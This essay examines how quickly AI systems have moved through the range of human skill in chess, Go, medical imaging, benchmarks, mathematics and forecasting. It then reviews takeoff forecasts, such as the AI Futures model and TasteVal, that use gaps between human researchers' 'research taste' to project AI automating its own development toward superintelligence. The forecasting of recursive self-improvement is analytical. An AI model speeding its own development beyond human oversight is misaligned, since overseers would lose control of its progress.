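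The medical case covers little of the human range, because the first program was already close to expert level. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with eye doctors on sensitivity (the share of diseased cases they catch) and specificity (the share of healthy cases they clear). The doctors averaged 82 and 95 percent, for a total of 177. The first program, from 1996, scored 88 and 84, for a total of 172. Three later programs had totals between 156 and 166, and Google's program reached 191 in late 2016. The researchers tested on different images, so the totals are only roughly comparable. Still, programs seem to have stayed a little below the experts for 20 years before jumping past them.

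### From crossing time to width

AI Impacts argued that such slow crossings undermine the idea that human abilities fill a narrow band. This inference assumes that machines improve at a constant speed, which is clearest in AI Impacts' estimate for the quiz show Jeopardy! Machines took two or three years to get from the level of the weaker champions to beating the best one in 2011. AI Impacts would be surprised if the gap between a beginner and a champion were less than four times that size, so it suggested a crossing time of at least a decade. But how fast machines improve depends on how many people work on the problem, how much money they have and how fast computers are.

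Early chess programs searched through all possible moves and replies. In the comments on Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a reader pointed out that the number of positions multiplies with each extra move, so exponential growth in computing power produced only linear growth in how far ahead programs could look. Suppose that looking one move further takes six times as much computing, and that computing power doubles every two years. A program then gains one move about every five years. A sponsor who pays for 36 times as much computing gains two moves at once, or about ten years of progress, even though the gap between beginners and champions hasn't changed.

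AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, is an even clearer example. In 2017 it went from random moves to superhuman chess in less than 24 hours of training. The earlier crossing took 49 years, though the human range in chess was just as wide. The training time excludes the decades of research that made AlphaZero possible, so it would be a misleading forecast of how long a new field takes. But because crossing time depends so heavily on when the count starts, it is a poor measure of how wide the human range is.

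The distance also depends on how much the people at the low end have practiced. A beginner at Go is ranked around 30 kyu. Players advance from there to 1 kyu, then through seven amateur dan grades, and the best professionals are stronger still. Among amateurs, one rank is worth roughly one stone of handicap, so a beginner is about 40 stones from the champion. If an ordinary adult who trained seriously for years would reach 2 dan, only about ten stones would separate that person from the champion, and most of the range that machines took over 30 years to cross would be a difference in practice.

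The crossing is even shorter when measured from a higher starting level. According to Slate Star Codex, no Go program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. The crossing took six months if it starts at professional level, but almost 20 years if it starts in 1997, when the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who gave it an 11-stone handicap.

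AI Impacts acknowledged that most of its examples were board games. Chess may have an unusually wide human range because brains didn't evolve to play it. Slate Star Codex compares a weak player to a child whose powerful computer is locked to run only Minecraft, and who must build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Most of the computer's power is wasted, and the same may be true of the brain's power when someone loses in a few moves. The human range in chess would then begin close to the worst possible play. People might be more alike on tasks that brains evolved for, such as recognizing objects and moving around them.

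Slate Star Codex doubted this explanation because self-driving cars seemed in 2017 to be stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. But those cars had far quicker reflexes than any person and were far worse at dealing with ice or animals on the road. Such a machine can stay inside the human range for years because its strengths and weaknesses average out. How long it takes to cross the range then depends mostly on how long engineers need to fix the weaknesses, rather than on the gap between poor and good drivers.

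Another reader raised a selection problem. People hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance of winning. Tasks such as long division, where machines went from useless to unbeatable within a few years, never become case studies, so any list of famous contests will overrepresent tasks where machines crossed the human range slowly.

### General-purpose models on a human scale

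The older machines each did one thing. A current general-purpose model takes dozens of tests, called benchmarks, and each benchmark is informative for only a short time, because weak models all fail it and strong ones all pass. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

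where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. This is the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, with a test in place of an opponent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 2, a model one unit stronger scores 88 percent.

Ho and colleagues had a computer find the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models whose tests overlap with both, much as a chain of games connects a beginner to Carlsen. Like Elo ratings, the scale has an arbitrary zero. The method assumes that one number can describe everything a model can do, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

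The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to the scale by treating each group as another model.

| Group | Position on the scale | When the best models cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people, mostly paid online workers | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists, educated in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
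| Domain experts, mostly with or near a doctorate | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

The dates come from a straight line through the scores of the three best models at each point in time. Average people and skilled generalists are 0.99 units apart, and the line crosses that gap in 14 months. It crosses the next gap, of 1.00 units, in 15 months, and the last gap, of 1.99 units, in 29 months. Because the line is straight, the rate is the same across all three gaps, roughly 0.8 units a year. The crossing times therefore give no information beyond the distances, and they can't show whether models speed up or slow down inside the human range.

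The distances depend on very few scores. Most groups have two to four, from studies with different time limits, incentives and numbers of people. One of the skilled generalists' scores is 22 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions where guessing would give 25 percent. Another comes from one doctoral student in computer science, who got 40 percent on hard mathematics problems.

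The top level is based on only two scores, both 90 percent. A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad earned one on the same mathematics problems, and the top player on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, earned the other. The best models of 2025 already scored above 90 percent on the mathematics problems, so the medalist's score can't explain why top performers are rated so far above them. The figure of 4.53, and therefore the 2027 date, must depend mainly on the GeoBench player's score.

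The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also had to leave out eight benchmarks, most of them tests of common sense or simple puzzles that are easy for people and used to be hard for models. With those included, average people ranked above domain experts, because the average people had mostly taken the tests that were hard for machines, while the experts had mostly taken science exams. People who can answer doctoral questions in chemistry can nearly always answer everyday questions too, but models often do better on the doctoral questions. The scale therefore works only for technical and scientific questions. Even for those, a commenter objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The Lab replied that its levels describe accuracy on well-defined questions under time limits and don't mean that a model could replace anyone.

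### What newer models have done to the projection

Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the Rosetta Stone scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The Lab places GPT-5 at 2.81 and Claude 3 Opus, which has an index value of 126.5, just above 1.54. One index point is therefore worth about 0.054 of the Lab's units, and the top performers' level corresponds to an index of about 182. This conversion is rough because the Lab left out some benchmarks and refitted the rest.

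In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 on the index. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. At that rate, the remaining 19 or 20 points would take about 17 months, until roughly the end of October 2027. Newer models thus stayed on the trend line through mid-2026, and the projection almost didn't change. They had also passed 2.97, the Lab's level for committees of experts, around the end of 2025.

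Models without long reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, closing the same gap between GPT-5 and the top human performers would take more than five years instead of a little over two.

The index also casts doubt on one of the earlier dates. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2, almost the same as Claude 3 Opus eleven months later. The skilled generalists score just below Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 may already have matched them. The straight line smooths over a year in which the best scores barely changed and a later period in which they rose quickly.

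### Mathematics, reasoning tests and forecasting

In mathematics, models passed the top human level earlier than projected. In July 2024, systems from Google DeepMind finished one point short of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored at gold level. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) describes the solution and a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

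More results followed within three months. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

AI models took about 14 months to go from an olympiad gold medal to a Millennium Prize problem. These are different tasks, since an olympiad contestant works alone for a few hours on problems that someone has already solved. Proofs of famous conjectures also show the best that models can do, but not how many other problems the same models tried and failed to solve. Comparing them with a leading mathematician over a whole career would require knowing that number.

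ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of small interactive games that come without instructions. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

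In those eight months, models went from almost no success to roughly human success. How much of that time they spent between the levels of weak and strong human players is unknown. The rise in score probably also exaggerates how much the models improved because, as Epoch AI explains, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score on a benchmark with a steep curve. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, with an α of 5, going from 1 to 70 percent takes only about 1.1 units of capability.

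Forecasting has the best direct comparison between machines and skilled people. In the second quarter of 2025, the forecasting website Metaculus had bots from 54 makers predict 348 events, and ten professional forecasters predicted 96 of them. The professionals beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. Each point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of the probability, so the professionals had typically given about 22 percent more probability to what actually happened. In its early 2026 tournament, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, Metaculus found that the gap had nearly closed. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026.

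The bots on that team were carefully built, and averaging ten of them removes some of their errors. Models without this help were only approaching the average of Metaculus's ordinary users in May 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a result similar to the Metaculus tie on a separate test.

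The crossing in forecasting covers only the top of the human range, because the bots were already fairly good in 2025. Astral Codex Ten points out that accuracy means little in absolute terms, since anyone can correctly predict that the sun will rise. Groups can only be compared on the same questions. The tie may also reflect a low limit on how well anyone can predict, in which case the 20 points would have been most of the improvement possible.

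### Old and new crossing times

| Crossing | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above any human rating, 2006 | 49 years |
| Technical benchmarks | Average people, December 2022 | Domain experts, May 2025 | 2.4 years |
| Technical benchmarks | Average people, December 2022 | Top performers, October 2027 (projected) | 4.8 years |
| Mathematics | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Millennium Prize problem, September 2026 | 14 months |
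| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1 percent, March 2026 | 70 to 100 percent, November 2026 | 8 months |
| Forecasting | 20 points behind professionals, spring 2025 | 0.26 points behind, summer 2026 | just over a year |

Some recent crossings are short because they start at a high skill level. Starting mathematics near the bottom of the range gives a fairer comparison with chess. In the spring of 2022, Google's best language model still got about four in ten grade-school word problems wrong. Progress from that level to a Millennium Prize problem took about four and a half years, less than a tenth of the time chess took.

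Machines have moved through the human range much faster in mathematics than in chess, and the difference must come mostly from faster progress rather than a narrower range. The range in mathematics runs from people who struggle with fractions to people who spend decades on one conjecture, so it's hard to believe that it's a tenth as wide as in chess. Companies now spend billions of dollars a year on models, while early chess programs were often the work of a few people with borrowed computer time. A general-purpose model also applies what it learned elsewhere to each new test, so one improvement can make it better at mathematics, coding and forecasting together.

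Fast crossings are therefore no better evidence that the human range is narrow than slow crossings were that it is wide. But they count against using the old case studies to forecast decades of progress between average and top human performance. They also count against forecasts of a jump in about a month, since models took more than two years to get from the level of average people to that of experts on technical benchmarks, and more time to reach the top.

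The recent list has the opposite selection problem from the older cases. A test that models pass within a year makes news, but a task on which they improve slowly has no crossing time to report until the crossing is complete. For example, AI Impacts placed robots that handle objects at the fumbling and slow end of the human range and didn't expect them to reach normal human ability soon.

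## Surveys and forecasting models that use the gap between AI researchers

Some forecasters expect AI to take over the work of improving AI. Each better system would then help build the next, which could speed up progress sharply. The size of the speedup depends partly on how much more a better researcher contributes.

AI companies test ideas by running experiments on expensive chips. Once AI can write all the code, adding more coders won't help much if the chips are already busy. But the company can still choose better research directions and experiments, and learn more from each result. Forecasters call this skill *research taste*. Nobody has seen a researcher with more taste than the best human, so forecasters measure how much human researchers differ in taste and extrapolate.

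### The multiplier and where it comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering, it was 3.25 times.

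This evidence is weak because it comes from eight friends' impressions of an imaginary company. It also covers only people already hired by a leading company. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at such a company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, so the best researcher in the whole field would have about ten times the taste of the median one, or more.

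In December 2025 the forecasting group AI Futures (2025) published a more detailed model. A reader who had discussed it with two of the developers summarized its equations in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations (SDs) higher, has a taste of 3.7. The model assumes a lognormal distribution, so each SD multiplies taste by the same factor:

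3.7^(1/3.1) = 1.53.

This spread is fairly ordinary. Its coefficient of variation is 44 percent, slightly below the 48 percent Hunter and colleagues found for output in professional jobs and far below what the differences in AI researchers' pay would suggest.

One of the developers replied that a survey of 12 people supports the shape of the curve, but advised taking the survey "with a huge grain of salt". If taste is lognormal, an SD should make the same proportional difference between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The typical answers implied that the ratio of the first to the second is 1.01 if the top person is the best of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if the best of 100. A ratio well above 1 would have meant that the top researchers are further ahead than a lognormal curve predicts.

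The model also extends the curve far beyond any human. The reader doubted whether someone nine SDs above the median could really find research ideas 50 times better. (The 50 is 3.7 cubed, which corresponds to 9.3 SDs. At exactly nine, the figure is 45.) Surveying people can't settle this, because even if all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had trained as AI researchers, the best would probably be less than seven SDs above the median.

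The developers' model includes limits that eventually slow the growth of taste, and they consider the exponential curve a good approximation only around the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland had earlier guessed that the best possible AI could be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at choosing experiments. They argued that the best researchers show no sign of clustering near a limit, and that the limit is unlikely to be exactly at the level of the best person anyone has met. This is a reasonable argument that AI could exceed the human range, but it doesn't show that AI could do so by a factor of 1,000, and they call their reasoning about the ceiling highly speculative.

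### Milestones measured in human gaps

These forecasters also use the human range to define their milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* matches the taste of the top human researcher. AI Futures defines a *superintelligent AI researcher* as one that exceeds the top researcher at a leading AI project by twice the gap between the top and median researchers there.

AI Futures measures the gap in SDs. If the top researcher is 3.1 SDs above the median, the superintelligent researcher is 6.2 SDs above the top researcher and 9.3 above the median. Its taste would be 3.7², or about 14, times that of the top human, before allowing for limits. The reader's example of someone nine SDs above the median is therefore close to one of the model's main milestones.

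*Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) must exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some professions select people more strictly than others, and strict selection would narrow the gap and so lower the bar for ASI. To avoid this, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the median we would see if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the profession.

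Under these definitions, whether AI has reached a milestone depends on how much human researchers differ as well as on what AI can do. If the top researcher had twice the median researcher's taste, a superintelligent researcher would need four times the top researcher's taste. If the top researcher had ten times the median's taste, it would need a hundred times the top researcher's. So two forecasters could agree about everything AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether it will have reached the milestone.

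### Which way a wider range pushes

In the AI Futures model, a wider human range mostly makes these milestones arrive earlier, even though AI has to improve more to cross that range.

The model measures AI's capability in *effective compute*, the amount of computing power that today's training methods would need to produce an equally good system. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of SDs with each doubling of effective compute. The superintelligent researcher is 9.3 SDs above the median whether the top human has twice the median's taste or ten times as much, so a wider human range doesn't change how many doublings AI needs to get from the median to that level. But a wider range makes each SD a larger increase in taste, and AI with more taste speeds up the research that produces the next improvement.

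Whether this feedback makes progress accelerate depends on two numbers. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles with each doubling of effective compute, and let β measure how much harder further software progress becomes. If the company gets no more chips and coding is already automatic, each doubling of research speed takes

*b* = 2^(β/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The developers' median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for *m*. Each doubling of effective compute then multiplies taste by 1.19 but makes progress 1.24 times as hard, so taste alone can't quite keep up. The result is a *b* of 1.2, meaning that each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last.

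If the speed of AI in SDs stays fixed, *m* is proportional to the logarithm of the top-to-median ratio. The table shows the effect of changing only that ratio, assuming that the developers' value of *m* corresponds to a ratio of 3.7.

| Top-to-median ratio in taste | Gain per SD | Superintelligent researcher's taste, relative to the top human | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
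| 2 | 1.25 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 3.7 | 1.5 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 5.3 | 1.7 | 28 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 100 | 0.8 |

Above a ratio of about 5.3, each doubling takes less time than the last, even without extra chips or better coding. The developers call this a taste-only singularity, and it occurs in 38 percent of their simulations. The difference between 3.7 and 5.3 is well within the uncertainty of a survey of a dozen people, but it determines whether progress in this part of the model accelerates or slows down.

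The model's developers describe an effect in the same direction. They list the ratio of top to median researchers as one of three inputs to *b*, along with how quickly AI's taste improves and how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a higher ratio, an AI that is still below the median performs worse, because each SD it falls short makes a bigger difference. But in the model, AI replaces only the people it is better than, so a weak AI's bad choices don't slow the company down.

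The older forecast worked in much the same way. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a company had done the equivalent of 10 years of research by the time AI matched its median researcher, and would need 5 more years of human work before AI matched its best. Total research would therefore grow by half. Going twice that distance again takes two more increases of half, which raises the total from 15 years to 34 and adds 19 years of human work. The calculation doesn't use the size of the gap in taste, so the result would still be 19 years if the gap were small. The gap affects only how much AI speeds up the work. With two such jumps, a superintelligent AI researcher makes progress about ten times as fast as a superhuman one if the ratio is 3.25, but only four times as fast if it is 2.

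In both models, a wider human range speeds up the feedback because AI's rate of progress is measured in human units. The AI Futures developers estimated how quickly AI's taste improves from how quickly AI moved through the human range on other tasks. That speed varies enormously between tasks, and AI took more than ten times as long in chess as in mathematics. There is also no strong reason why AI should gain SDs of taste at the same rate whether an SD is worth 25 percent or 110 percent. If AI's taste instead doubled at a fixed rate, a wider human range would not speed up the feedback, and AI would take longer to reach the top of that range.

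### Counting better researchers as more researchers

Tom Davidson models how AI could speed up its own development. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he and a co-author use a different unit, converting improvements in AI into an equivalent increase in the number of researchers working in parallel.

To illustrate such a conversion, suppose that one SD of taste makes a team's research 1.53 times as productive, and that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, which is roughly the penalty AI Futures applies to coders working in parallel. A team would then have to be 2.3 times as large (1.53²) to match a gain of one SD, and a team of median researchers would have to be 14 times as large to match a team of top ones. If output grew only with the fourth root of team size, the median team would have to be 187 times as large.

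A wider range again speeds up the forecast, because each SD then counts as more extra researchers. But the conversion assumes that enough ordinary researchers can replace an excellent one. No number of ordinary researchers is enough if researchers of the same quality mostly notice the same things, as in Epoch AI's example of a company that can run ten experiments.

Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar objection. Davidson relied mainly on efficiency, such as how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old system, and doubled the estimate to allow for systems also becoming more capable. Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling is not enough, because an older method may never gain some abilities, however much computing power it gets. As an analogy, they think Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best engines. Partly for this reason, they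 estimated that each doubling of research effort produces roughly four doublings in the value of AI's research, while Davidson estimated 2 in 2022 and 1.2 later.

### Timing researchers and machines on the same problems

Giving many researchers the same problem and scoring the results measures the gap between them more directly than surveys, which record what people believe about their colleagues. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research problems. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Of these attempts, 18 percent made no measurable improvement on the starting solution, and 24 percent matched or beat a strong reference solution.

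That is a wide spread, but it doesn't give a useful top-to-median ratio, because a score of zero means only that someone failed to improve the starting solution in one working day. The comparison with AI also depended on the time limit. The AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

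RE-Bench tested choosing experiments and programming them together. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two. In each of its eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, a person or an AI model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

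The main score is a *compute multiplier*. If the expert baseline needs 40 chip-hours to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

About three people attempted each task, so the model was 2.3 times as good as the best of about three people, not the best of 24. If compute multipliers follow the AI Futures curve for taste, the best of three researchers is typically 1.4 times as good as the median. Opus 5.5 would then be about 3.3 times as good as the median researcher, close to the 3.7 times at the 99.9th percentile. The interval runs from 1.6 to 6.2 times the median, so the model could be merely good or well beyond any human. The best attempts may also have been lucky, and better than those researchers usually manage. In that case, the baseline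 was even further above a typical researcher than this estimate assumes, and so was Opus 5.5.

TasteVal covers only part of research taste, but on that part, AI had passed an expert baseline by October 2026. This is much earlier than AI Futures expected. Under Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, AI's taste would match that of the median researcher at an AI company around May 2030.

How fast AI appears to progress depends on the scale used to measure it. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. But when they compared only final results, with a naive solution scored as 0 and the expert baseline as 1, models' scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

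Both can be true because later improvements take longer. Suppose an expert works for 40 hours but reaches 95 percent of the final score in the first 20. A model that reaches 95 percent after 40 hours is almost as good by final score, but its compute multiplier is only 0.5. At the recent rate, AI would go from the median researcher's taste to 3.7 times that level in less than six months, compared with over two years at the earlier rate.

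Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures model, using Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings. In those settings, taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the compute multiplier on TasteVal has recently doubled every 4.6 points. The change raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 percent and moved the median date for ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. AI Futures had already moved its own forecasts to earlier dates before TasteVal came out, in an update about three months after it published the model.

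Measuring AI's taste directly also makes the rate of doubling independent of how much people differ, so the width of the human range affects only where the milestones lie. At 3.0 months per doubling, AI would need 11 months to go from the top human's taste to 14 times as much. If the top-to-median ratio were ten instead of 3.7, the milestone would be a hundred times the top human's taste, and AI would need 20 months at the same rate.

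### What short tasks leave out

TasteVal starts after someone has chosen the problem. The tasks have clear goals, run on a single chip, and can usually be scored in less than ten minutes. At a leading AI company, experiments can use thousands of chips at once, and researchers often have to work out for themselves whether they are making progress.

To test the effect of clear goals, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance. The experts' results came from the version with scores, so they might also have done worse without them. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check, a weakness that matters more when results are noisy.

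The tasks also revealed little about original ideas. None of the 540 solutions that models submitted contained a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, so the lack of new components may reflect the 40-hour limit and the kind of task more than a difference between people and AI.

AI models have been less impressive at choosing research problems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. In the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the researchers agreed 83 percent of the time.

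Agreement with researchers is an imperfect test, because a model with better taste than theirs would sometimes disagree with them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would have scored badly. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind in the concrete approaches.

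A good choice of problem may take years to show its value, and a single choice can affect the work of hundreds of people. The reader who summarized the AI Futures model objected that it averages taste over all researchers, so the few best people count for little more than their share of the staff. If those few set the direction for everyone else, the gap between a top and a median researcher could be much larger than 3.7, and a 40-chip-hour experiment would miss most of it.
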